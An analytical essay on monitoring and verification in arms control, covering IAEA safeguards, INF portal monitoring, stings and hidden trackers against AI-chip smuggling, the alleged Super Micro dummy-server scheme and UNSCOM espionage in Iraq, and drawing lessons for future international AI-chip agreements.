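A government that knows where the cameras are can cheat somewhere else. Before 1991, the IAEA concentrated on declared sites because it assumed that inspectors would notice links between them and any secret programme. *Future Directions in IAEA Safeguards* (Carlson, 2018) explains that Iraq's secret weapons programme had no obvious links to declared sites, and inspections missed it until Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. Baker found that the pre-1991 system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, although other governments or inspectors discovered the programmes, or the governments running them abandoned them, before they produced a weapon.

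Iraq's case shows that a country can have a clean record at declared sites while running a large programme elsewhere, so the record gives other states less assurance than it seems to. The case doesn't prove that monitoring pushed the programme to undeclared sites, because a government building a bomb has reasons to hide it from its neighbours even without inspectors in the country.

On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the attacks began that morning. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under the IAEA's current rules, a country must provide design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility.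 Iran stopped following this rule in February 2021. An older version required the information no later than about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Early notice would have given the agency more time to look at the site before it became inaccessible.

Moving the cheating to secret sites also takes effort, and how much depends on how much of the supply chain inspectors can watch. If they watch only enrichment plants, a cheat needs one secret plant and can supply it with material and machines from the declared programme. If they also watch mines, stores and centrifuge workshops, the cheat has to build secret versions of those too.

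The earlier formula for deterrence can include this cost. Suppose undetected cheating gains a government 1, getting caught loses it 4, and a separate supply chain costs *c*, which it pays either way. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the detection probability is below

*(1 − c) / 5*

Without the extra cost of the supply chain, deterring a government takes a 20% chance of finding its secret site, so a 5% chance is not enough. That threshold falls to 10% if the supply chain costs half of what the government would gain, and to 5% if it costs three quarters.

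A longer chain is also easier to discover. If a secret programme needs five hidden facilities and each has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 23%. That risk would deter the government even if all five facilities cost nothing. In practice the chances aren't fully independent, since an intelligence service that misses one facility may miss the others for the same reason.

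Both effects disappear if monitoring of the supply chain lapses. Since 2021, Iran could have equipped a secret plant with centrifuges from workshops that the IAEA already knew about, because nobody was counting their output. The cameras that Iran removed in 2022 therefore mattered for finding undeclared sites as well as for monitoring the sites where they were installed. The equivalent for AI would be to track the output of the few factories that make the most advanced chips.

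### Who can switch it off

The cameras and gates in these cases all depended on the host's consent. The Soviet Union withheld consent over one machine for less than a month, while Iran has withheld it for years. One likely reason is that the INF Treaty was reciprocal. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors at Magna, and each government knew that the other could retaliate in kind. Iran had no inspectors in American or European plants, and the United States had already left the nuclear deal.

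Legal obligations give monitoring only limited protection. The IAEA insists that Iran can't suspend its ordinary safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It has repeated this since July 2025 but hasn't regained access to the bombed sites. The legal obligation did matter in 2022, when Iran removed the voluntary cameras but left the required ones in place.

An agreement between two AI powers could be reciprocal, like the INF Treaty, but the parties would have less time to settle a dispute. Missiles that left Votkinsk without a scan still existed a month later, so the United States could keep looking for them. If a large cluster sent no data for a month, monitors would miss a third of a three-month training run.

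### How the cost compares with visits

Resident inspectors require a lot of staff time and infrastructure. Thirty people at one gate for a year add up to 10,950 person-days. A short-notice inspection under the same treaty involved at most ten inspectors for 24 hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, so the gate took as much time on site as about 1,100 visits of that size. This comparison excludes preparation and travel for the visits, construction at Votkinsk, where Soviet crews built three dormitories and an office block, and the ten planeloads of cargo that the US Air Force flew in during January 1989 alone.

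Unattended equipment needs far fewer people. The IAEA serviced its instruments in Iran every three months. Somebody still has to review the recordings, and a camera can't open a canister or follow up a suspicion. Inspectors can also combine this equipment with visits, using seals and cameras to preserve one visit's findings until the next.

Whether short-notice inspection or continuous monitoring is more intrusive depends on what the host wants to protect. A short-notice team goes inside a site but leaves within a day, while the resident monitors at Votkinsk stayed for years but never entered the plant and saw only what came out. The next arms treaty, START, made this monitoring even less revealing by dropping the X-rays, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. Instead, monitors measured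 each canister, inspected it by eye and recorded the unique identifier inscribed on each missile. A camera inside a building is intrusive in both ways, since it shows the interior and stays in place.

Gate monitoring also suits only objects that are too big to smuggle out. A missile stage three metres long has to leave on a large vehicle through a gate, whereas an AI chip fits in a bag.

In 2009 the United States and Russia agreed to end monitoring at Votkinsk by the time START expired, according to the text published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. New START relied instead on 18 short-notice visits a year. If each visit put ten inspectors on site for one day, the total for the whole country would be 180 person-days a year, which is less than the team at the Votkinsk gate worked in a week.

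## What do customs and export enforcement show about stings and hidden trackers?

AI chips are small enough to slip past the kind of gate monitoring that worked for missiles, so American investigators also use hidden trackers and undercover agents to catch people who divert them. However well these methods work, they can't deter smugglers who have never heard of them. Inspectors who want to deter smuggling as well as catch smugglers therefore have to reveal some of what they do.

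### Letting part of the secret out

An inspector can announce that it runs stings without saying which offers are fake. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a buyer gains 1 from a forbidden purchase and loses 4 if caught, so a 20% risk of being caught is enough to deter the purchase. If smugglers make 50 genuine black-market offers a year, adding 13 fake ones brings the buyer's risk to 13 in 63, or 21%. Inspectors can't tell in advance which shipments smugglers will divert, so random inspections would have to cover a fifth of all shipments to have the same effect. With 10,000 shipments a year, that means 2,000 inspections.

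This assumes that buyers can't recognise a fake seller. A buyer who deals only with old acquaintances runs a much lower risk. A government that diverts chips already inside its own borders doesn't need a seller.

The inspector can also publicise cases afterwards, although smugglers may give more weight to their own experience. Suppose a smuggler thinks it equally likely that the authorities catch 5% or 30% of diverted shipments. The average is 17.5%, just below the threshold, so the smuggler tries a shipment. If it gets through, the estimate falls to about 16%, and after five successes it falls to 9%. Hearing beforehand that agents had caught somebody else's shipment would have raised the estimate to 26% and deterred the smuggler. News of arrests therefore deters smugglers most before they have had a run of successes. They may also discount the news, because governments announce their catches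 but rarely know how many shipments they miss.

An agreement could also leave the odds of being checked vague, an approach economists have tested in the laboratory. In *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* (1992), Alm, Jackson and McKee gave participants an income and let them choose how much to declare for tax, knowing they might be audited and fined. Some knew the exact rules, while others were uncertain about them. Uncertainty made people declare more when their taxes bought them nothing, but less when the money paid for something the whole group shared. An AI agreement looks more like the second case, because each party gives up some computing in return for the others' restraint. People playing for small sums are weak evidence of how governments would behave, but the result suggests that vagueness does not always help.

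In an earlier experiment, published in 1982, Spicer and Thomas found that evasion fell clearly as the audit rate rose when people knew the rate precisely. The response was weaker when their information was vague. An inspector who keeps the audit rate vague may therefore gain little by raising it.

Vagueness, like a secret inspection rate, makes the most sense for an inspector that can't reach the threshold, and only while the other side overestimates its risk of being caught.

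### Which secrets are safe to reveal

States face a similar choice with secret weapons and intelligence methods. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) examines how the United States handled such capabilities during the Cold War. Revealing a capability can deter a rival, but it also helps the rival work out how to defeat it. Green and Long argue that a state loses little by revealing a capability if the rival has no good response or if the state has another way to do the same job.

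By this test, revealing the use of undercover sellers is safer than revealing the use of trackers. A smuggler who learns that some sellers are agents still can't tell which ones, but one who learns about trackers can open the boxes and look for them.

Suppose secret trackers would expose 30% of diverted shipments, and smugglers who search for trackers find 70% of them. Announcing the trackers would prompt smugglers to search, which would cut the detection probability to 9%, too low to deter a smuggler whose threshold is 20%. The inspector would lose most of its detections and gain no deterrence. The cost of searching could still deter smugglers, but by the earlier formula it would have to exceed 55% of the profit from the shipment, and opening some boxes costs far less than that.

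### Hidden trackers in server shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. Its report, published in The Citizen as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, relied on two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server trade. Agents used trackers only in selected shipments that they were already investigating. They usually hid the trackers in the packaging of servers from companies such as Dell and Super Micro. Reuters couldn't establish how often agents had used trackers or when they had started.

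American customs officers have used this method since at least 1985, when they intercepted a crate of export-controlled equipment at a Houston airport with a search warrant and put a tracker in it. Agents today sometimes need only administrative approval, but a judge's warrant makes it easier to use the results in a criminal trial. A company that isn't under suspicion may know about the tracker and consent to it. Nvidia said it doesn't put secret tracking devices in its products, according to The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025).

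Smugglers knew about the hidden trackers before the public did. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly checked diverted servers for trackers, and another source had seen videos of resellers removing them. An affidavit from an American prosecution earlier that month quotes a message telling a defendant to check a set of servers for a tracker and "look for it carefully".

None of these people had stopped smuggling. That is weak evidence that trackers don't deter smugglers, because anyone who had quit would have had little reason to talk to Reuters. But it suggests that experienced smugglers treat trackers as a routine risk of the trade.

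Agents have responded by hiding trackers in harder-to-find places. One shipment of Dell servers in 2024 carried large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones in the packaging and others inside the servers. A reseller who finds a large tracker may stop looking, though Reuters didn't report why agents used several kinds.

Trackers remain useful against large operations even when smugglers search for them. With searching, a 9% risk of being caught per shipment adds up to 61% over ten shipments, compared with 97% if nobody searches. A state that wants thousands of chips for a forbidden training run may need many shipments. However, a smuggler who finds a tracker learns that agents are watching that route and can switch to another.

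### Dummy servers for the inspectors

In March 2026, prosecutors brought a much larger case involving Super Micro, one of the companies whose servers carried trackers. They charged three men with conspiring to divert its servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors called a "fixer". The company is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

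The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the accused men had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claim that it would use them itself. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors say that the scheme became "more brazen over time", as one would expect if each success made the conspirators see less risk.

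Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped control what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases meant to show that the buyer had enough data centre space. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes a further allegation that an auditor who should have been at one site was elsewhere, enjoying himself at the buyer's expense.

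During the scheme, the conspirators allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers to make the warehouses look full. These dummies were on display for a Super Micro audit in August 2025, and the conspirators allegedly reused some of them for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies.

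Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in March 2027, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Chang had not appeared in court by October, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

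### What notice and cameras contributed

The Justice Department's announcement doesn't say how much warning the warehouse had of either visit. If the allegations are true, the conspirators knew about the December inspection early enough to unpack, relabel and repack dummies. An unannounced visit might have caught them before they finished.

But short notice alone would not have solved the problem, because the replicas already existed. A conspirator could keep a warehouse of correctly labelled dummies ready for any visitor. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers has almost no chance of noticing them, even on a surprise visit.

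Testing the machines would work much better. If every server is a dummy, an inspector who switches on one will discover the fraud. Even if one in ten is real, three tests have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one dummy. The inspector has to choose the machines, since a dishonest host will point to the real ones. Inspectors should also ask why a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers and leave them in boxes.

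Paperwork is just as easy to fake. Gerut notes that an earlier internal investigation at Super Micro reviewed 11 export transactions in 2024 and found no evidence of diversion. Prosecutors allege that the scheme was under way at the time.

Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations that the Commerce Department's inspector was not supposed to see. The Justice Department published images that it says show Sun and the broker working on the dummies. It didn't say who owned the cameras, so the footage could have come from covert surveillance or the warehouse's ordinary security system.

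In either case, the footage suggests that advance notice can help inspectors. A host with something to hide has to act before the visit, and an inspector who is already watching can learn more from those preparations than from the visit. At a data centre, inspectors could announce an inspection and then check satellite images for trucks arriving overnight. This tactic would be less useful against a forbidden training run, which an operator can stop without moving anything.

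### An undercover agent in New Jersey

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) describes another case, an undercover operation against AI chip smugglers, in unusual detail. It is a sworn statement by Tyler Fox, a Commerce Department agent, and its claims about the defendant are allegations. According to Fox, investigators learned on 10 May 2025 that a New Jersey warehouse was holding pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China. Two days later, an undercover agent went there and saw two men covering Nvidia's labels with stickers for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. One of the men said the new labels were for "export purposes".

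Agents removed the goods the next day. The people waiting for the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered $1 million to get them back, which the agent accepted. On 27 May, six people came to check the chips against an inventory, and $1 million arrived in a bank account the government had set up. Three trucks came to collect the cargo the next morning, but Commerce Department agents detained the shipment, which was worth about $30.3 million.

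At least four of the six people worked for a Virginia company run by Benlin Yuan, whom Fox accuses of organising the inspection. The prosecution is part of a wider case involving at least $160 million worth of chips that smugglers exported or tried to export, according to The Wire China. Yuan and another man, Fanyue Gong, have pleaded not guilty, while a third, Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty. The Department of Justice says Hsu and his company received more than $50 million from China to help fund the scheme.

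This sting was unusual because the agent didn't offer anyone a chance to buy forbidden chips. The smugglers already had them and had started to disguise them. The operation mainly helped investigators identify the people behind the smuggling. A tracker in the same pallets might have shown where the chips went, but not who would pay to recover them or which employees would come to count them.

It also depended on a tip from an interview, which led agents to the warehouse. Without that tip, they would have had no pallets to seize and nobody to bargain with.

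### What customs services have learned

Customs officers can't open every container, so, like treaty inspectors, they have to decide how much checking is enough. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) summarises a model of this problem by Haphuriwat and colleagues. In the model, partial inspection can deter smugglers in theory, but inspectors will probably have to check everything unless the smuggler faces heavy retaliation. The threshold formula from the earlier examples gives the same answer. If smugglers who get caught lose only a quarter of what they would have gained by succeeding, the detection probability has to reach 80% to deter them.

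Even when a check stops one kind of smuggling, smugglers may switch to another. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a customs reform in the Philippines, where inspectors checked many imports before they left the exporting country. Small shipments had been exempt, and some importers used the exemption to avoid duty. When the government extended inspection to smaller shipments, importers used this method less but sent more goods through duty-free export zones. Yang couldn't rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

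Importers switched more often for products with high tariffs and large volumes. Yang attributes this to a fixed cost of switching, which is worth paying only when enough money is at stake. Stricter checks on AI chips might deter a trader with a few dozen chips but lead an organisation moving thousands to look for another route. An inspectorate that watched only the original route would see violations fall and conclude that the new checks had worked.

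In the model by Deutsch and colleagues, extra inspection can even reduce the number of violations that inspectors catch. Suppose a smuggler can use a large port, where success is worth 2, or a small one, where it is worth 1. The penalty for getting caught is 4 at either port. Customs can divide its inspections between the two however it likes.

If customs can inspect just under 25% of shipments at the large port and none at the small one, the smuggler uses only the large port, and inspectors catch almost 25% of the smuggled shipments. If customs has slightly more capacity, the large port is no more attractive to the smuggler than the small one, and in equilibrium the smuggler uses each port half the time. Customs has almost no capacity left for the small port, so it catches only about 12.5% of smuggled shipments overall.

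The catch rate doesn't return to 25% until customs has twice its original capacity. With three times its original capacity, customs can inspect half the shipments at the large port and a quarter at the small one, which is enough to stop the smuggling. An inspectorate partway through such an expansion could easily mistake its falling catch rate for success or for failure.

### Testing the inspectors

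Governments also use stings to test their own officers. In 2005, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, drove small amounts of radioactive material into the United States from Canada and Mexico. Radiation monitors went off at both crossings, and officers stopped the vehicles but let them in after the investigators showed forged documents.

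The test showed that the monitors worked but the check failed, because officers had no quick way to find out whether a licence was genuine. Anyone relying on the number of alarms would have thought the border was secure. The dummy servers relied on a similar weakness, since an inspector could read a serial number without confirming that it belonged to the machine.

Publishing test results, like announcing an inspection rate that is too low, can show people that they are unlikely to be caught. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got weapons and fake explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Anyone planning an attack could have concluded that the chance of getting caught was about 4%. The results of the Government Accountability Office's border tests were less risky to publish once officials could fix the fault that let forged licences work.

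A treaty inspectorate could test itself in the same way. With the owner's consent, it could have someone replace a few chips in a data centre with dummies and see whether its inspectors noticed. This would measure how often a visit finds an existing violation, a number used in the earlier formulas that inspectors otherwise have to guess. The parties could keep the details of any failure private until the inspectors had corrected it.

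### Did the sting create the crime?

Courts worry that a sting may persuade someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed, which is entrapment under American law. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had ordered illegal material by post after government agents spent 26 months sending him letters and surveys. Prosecutors had failed to prove, as the law required, that he was ready to commit the crime before the government first approached him.

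On Fox's account, the New Jersey operation was easier to justify. The chips had arrived and workers were relabelling them before the undercover agent spoke to anyone, and the smugglers proposed the payment. An agent who offered a struggling company scarce chips at half price, and kept calling until it agreed, would have learned much less about what the company did on its own.

### Why stings say little about the scale of smuggling

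Agents investigate people they already suspect. If 12 of 20 tracked shipments end up in a forbidden country, that may only mean that the agents had good tips, not that smugglers divert 60% of all shipments.

Prosecutions can't establish the total amount of smuggling either, only a minimum. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors in another case said that a scheme had sent 400 Nvidia chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that agents had disrupted two further attempts. A rise in the number of such cases could mean that smuggling has increased, that enforcement has improved, or both.

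Putting trackers in randomly chosen shipments would give a better estimate of how many are diverted. If agents tracked 300 shipments chosen at random from 10,000 and three went to a forbidden country, they could estimate that smugglers were diverting about 1% of the total, or 100 shipments. With only three cases, the true figure could easily be half or double that. Random trackers would catch fewer smugglers than the same number placed on tips, so investigators seeking convictions have little reason to use them. States that want to know whether an agreement is working have a much stronger reason to do so.

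### Stings between states

American agents could run the New Jersey operation because the warehouse, the bank account and some of the suspects were in the United States. They could get warrants, seize the chips and arrest people. These powers are weaker across a border. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, and American agents can't arrest the buyers in China.

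The problem is worse when the buyer is a government, because an American court can try the seller but has no practical way to punish the buyer. In October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government.

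Suppose instead that an agent of one treaty party posed as a chip smuggler in another party's capital, and an official there agreed to buy chips. The agent would probably be breaking local law and could go to prison as a spy. The official's government could say that the agent had invented the crime, or that the official had been running a sting of his own. No court would have authority to decide which government was telling the truth, and the accuser would have to expose its agent to prove its claim.

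A government has police powers over its own companies, so an agreement could leave each party to run stings in its own country. Each government would pose as a black-market seller to its cloud companies and chip dealers, then report how many offers it made and how many people accepted. This could deter private smugglers in countries that took the stings seriously. It would not stop a government that wanted the chips for itself, and the other parties would have to trust the figures that government reported.

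## What does secret monitoring do to trust between states?

Secret monitoring damages trust most when a state hides it inside an inspection system that the other side has accepted. Rival powers have tolerated each other's spy satellites for decades and have promised not to interfere with them. But when newspapers reported that American intelligence had used United Nations arms inspectors in Iraq as cover, the reports discredited the whole inspectorate, including people who had known nothing about it.

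### How UN inspectors took up intelligence work

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Economic sanctions were supposed to last until Iraq had disarmed. Scott Ritter, a former US marine who led some of the most confrontational inspections, says in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that Iraq accepted these terms while planning to hide much of what it had.

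In July 1992, a tip from an intelligence service led inspectors to the agriculture ministry in Baghdad, where they expected to find an archive of weapons documents. Iraq refused to let them in, so they parked outside and waited. Crowds pelted their cars with vegetables, and the inspectors left after a man tried to stab one of them through a window. Ritter says the Security Council did nothing. When a team finally got inside weeks later, the documents were gone.

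Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led the commission, concluded that visits and aerial photographs weren't enough. The commission had no photo interpreters of its own, so it borrowed them from governments. From July 1995, Israeli specialists helped it study pictures from American U-2 spy planes. A month later, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and it became clear how much Iraq had been hiding. The commission then began to collect its own intelligence as well as receive it from others.

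### Two eavesdropping operations

The operation UNSCOM's leaders knew about was code-named Shake the Tree. It used commercial scanners to pick up the low-powered radios with which Iraqi security services directed the hiding of weapons. In January 1999 the US government confirmed that it had installed the equipment, and said the commission had asked for it.

*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), a Washington Post investigation published that March, described another operation, hidden in UNSCOM's camera system. The commission monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites remotely. At first inspectors had to drive out and collect the tapes, but from March 1996 radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad, with Iraq's consent. According to Gellman, the technicians the United States lent to build the relays were intelligence operatives, who hid antennas inside that could intercept microwave messages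 between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

These messages had little to do with forbidden weapons. One inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. American officials wanted their own source because they didn't want to rely on a multinational body that might stop operating. They didn't tell Ekeus or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, although Gellman's sources said the CIA informed Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both men.

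Gellman relied on government documents and unnamed officials, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. But Ritter says he once came across activity in Iraq that looked like unauthorised American spying and reported it to Duelfer, who advised him to stop looking into it. Ritter adds that he could have been wrong.

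Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points to two differences between the hidden antennas and Shake the Tree: the commission didn't know about the antennas, and their purpose lay outside its mandate. But in practice Shake the Tree also went beyond the mandate. Washington gave Butler and Duelfer the parts of the intercepts that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. The security services that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, and press reports in January 1999 said that the information had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq the previous month. The commission's consent mattered a great deal to the UN, but it can't have made much difference to the people who were bombed.

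### Why a state might take the risk

American officials considered that they might discredit international arms control, according to Gellman, but they thought discovery unlikely. They seem to have been too confident. UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals whenever a U-2 flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN building. Britain intercepted the agent's message to Tehran and asked the Americans for an explanation in May 1997, but didn't get one.

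A state in this position also has a reason to take risks that are bad for everyone else. Suppose the intercepts are worth 3 units a year to the state that collects them, and there is a 10% chance each year that somebody exposes the operation. Exposure would do 100 units of harm to the members of the agreement, including 20 to the state responsible. That state expects to gain 3 units a year and lose 2, so it goes ahead, although the expected loss to the whole group is 10 units a year.

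### What ended the commission?

The newspaper reports came too late to have caused Iraq to throw the inspectors out. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before the American and British bombing.

But Iraqi officials may have known more than the newspapers reported. In June 1996 the United States was backing a coup by officers in the Special Republican Guard while an UNSCOM team was inspecting Special Republican Guard sites. Ritter says nine of the team were CIA covert operatives, there to provide planning and communications. He has no direct evidence that they helped the plotters. But Iraq had infiltrated the plot months earlier, and an Iraqi told him the inspectors were being used to support the plot.

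Ritter blames the end of UNSCOM on Butler, for letting Washington decide which inspections went ahead, and on the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, for saying in March 1997 that sanctions would stay whether or not Iraq disarmed. He discounts Iraqi obstruction and the Security Council's failure to enforce its resolutions because the commission had survived both for seven years. This reasoning is not conclusive, since seven years of obstruction can wear down support that would have survived one. Ritter had also fallen out with both of the people he blames.

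Mathews (2004), in *UN Inspection in Iraq Was No Sham*, thinks the weakness lay in the Security Council, where Iraq played the permanent members against each other until political support for inspections gave way. By early 1999, the United States and Britain wanted Iraq fully disarmed before sanctions were lifted, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift them and rely on monitoring to stop Iraq from rearming. The Council would have had that argument even without hidden antennas, so Iraqi obstruction and the split over sanctions explain the end of inspections better than the spying does.

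The spying reports had a larger effect later, when they made UNSCOM much harder to revive. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. Butler, who already had critics on the Council before the reports, announced in February that he wouldn't seek another term. In March, a UN panel recommended that monitoring in Iraq should become "if anything, more intrusive", but that UN employees should replace experts on loan from governments wherever possible.

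In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN. Russia, China and France abstained. Iraq didn't admit the new inspectors until November 2002, when it faced an invasion, so the country had gone almost four years without inspectors. The new inspectors had only a few weeks at full strength before the war.

### Why states tolerate spy satellites

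The United States and the Soviet Union protected some secret collection in their arms control agreements. The 1972 treaty on missile defences and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles both relied on national technical means of verification, chiefly satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or deliberately hide things in ways that would impede it. Later treaties, including the INF Treaty and New START, repeated these promises.

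Satellites collect plenty of intelligence that has nothing to do with treaties, so, like the antennas in Iraq, they were not used only for verification. The table shows where the cases differ.

| | Satellites under the 1972 agreements | Shake the Tree | Reported antennas in UNSCOM's relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collected | Each government, for itself | UNSCOM and the United States | The United States |
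| Did the inspectorate's leaders know? | There was no inspectorate | Yes | Reportedly only the American deputy |
| Did the other side have the same right? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the inspectorate serve as cover? | No | Partly | Yes |

Reciprocity protected the satellites, as it later protected the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna. Iraq had no such hold over the United States.

Using inspections as cover for spying also puts the inspections at risk. A government that learns more about a rival's satellite can't stop it from passing overhead, but it can refuse to let inspectors in. A host that finds one hidden antenna has grounds to suspect every camera the inspectors have installed. When the spying is exposed, the collecting state therefore loses its secret source, and everyone else loses the legitimate monitoring.

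### Can monitoring reveal too much?

Even honest inspectors see things that would be useful in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

In their model, a state can try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. The other side also finds out if it succeeds, and in either case the agreement ends. Let *S* be the most that the agreement could offer the state as a reward for complying, and *G* what successful arming would gain it. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the state can be kept to the agreement if

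*(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k*

The left side is the reward it expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. With S = 10, G = 30, k = 1 and a 20% chance of success, *τ* has to be at least 37.5%. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the minimum rises to about 71%.

There is also a maximum detection rate. Suppose that inspections thorough enough to detect more than 60% of attempts would reveal so much about the state's defences that its rival would prefer to attack. The two sides then have room for a deal if the minimum is 37.5%, but not if it is 71%, even though both would be better off without an arms race. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, there would be no maximum, and in the model a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

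Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because the Admiralty feared revealing stocks that had fallen to "a dangerously low level", and ministers worried that if France saw how little Britain had, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The INF Treaty became possible after the two sides settled on narrower checks, such as the scanner at Votkinsk, which didn't reveal the details of legal missiles.

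Iraq's motives are harder to interpret. Coe and Vaynman point out that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons and protected him. They conclude that he feared for his life more than for his weapons secrets. Obstruction at these sites doesn't prove this, because a government with weapons to hide would have guarded the same places. In September 1997, for instance, the inspector Diane Seaman caught two security officers leaving a building with briefcases of papers, which Ritter says referred to biological work. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings are better evidence for their conclusion, because in them officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

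Washington mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections if the inspections hadn't endangered the regime, and that this would have prevented the 2003 war. Their own model gives a reason to doubt this. If Albright meant what she said in 1997, Iraq could expect little reward for complying, which makes *S* close to zero. With *S* = 0 in the example above, even certain detection wouldn't deter cheating, because the state would have nothing to lose.

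New technology can ease the trade-off or make it worse. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) lists three questions to ask about any new device: how much it lets a state see without the other state's help, whether the parties can demonstrate control over the information it collects, and whether it makes hiding easier. The hidden antennas in Iraq were an extreme example of failed control, because neither Iraq nor UNSCOM's leaders could tell what the relays were collecting.

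Daley thinks AI agreements could get caught in a loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. The monitored state also has to worry that a rival could store harmless-looking records of chip use and later analyse them with better AI.

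### Giving secret intelligence to inspectors

Inspectors still need help from intelligence services, as the tip about the agriculture ministry shows, but the services are often reluctant to give it. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, describe a disclosure dilemma in which revealing evidence of a violation helps to enforce the rules but also shows the violator how to avoid detection next time. After the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, the CIA complained in a memo that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was lying about its nuclear weapons programme but kept them secret.

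Removing the sensitive details before publication often fails because it leaves an interested party's accusation without the evidence. Carnegie and Carson propose giving the details to an international organisation, which stores them securely, checks them against other information and publishes only its conclusions. Its security doesn't have to be perfect. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states to hack into some of its systems, but the arrangement still kept the information from nearly everyone else.

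There is some evidence that this works. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a study of the IAEA by the same two scholars, found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The finding about sharing is probably more reliable, because many other things affect whether countries build such facilities.

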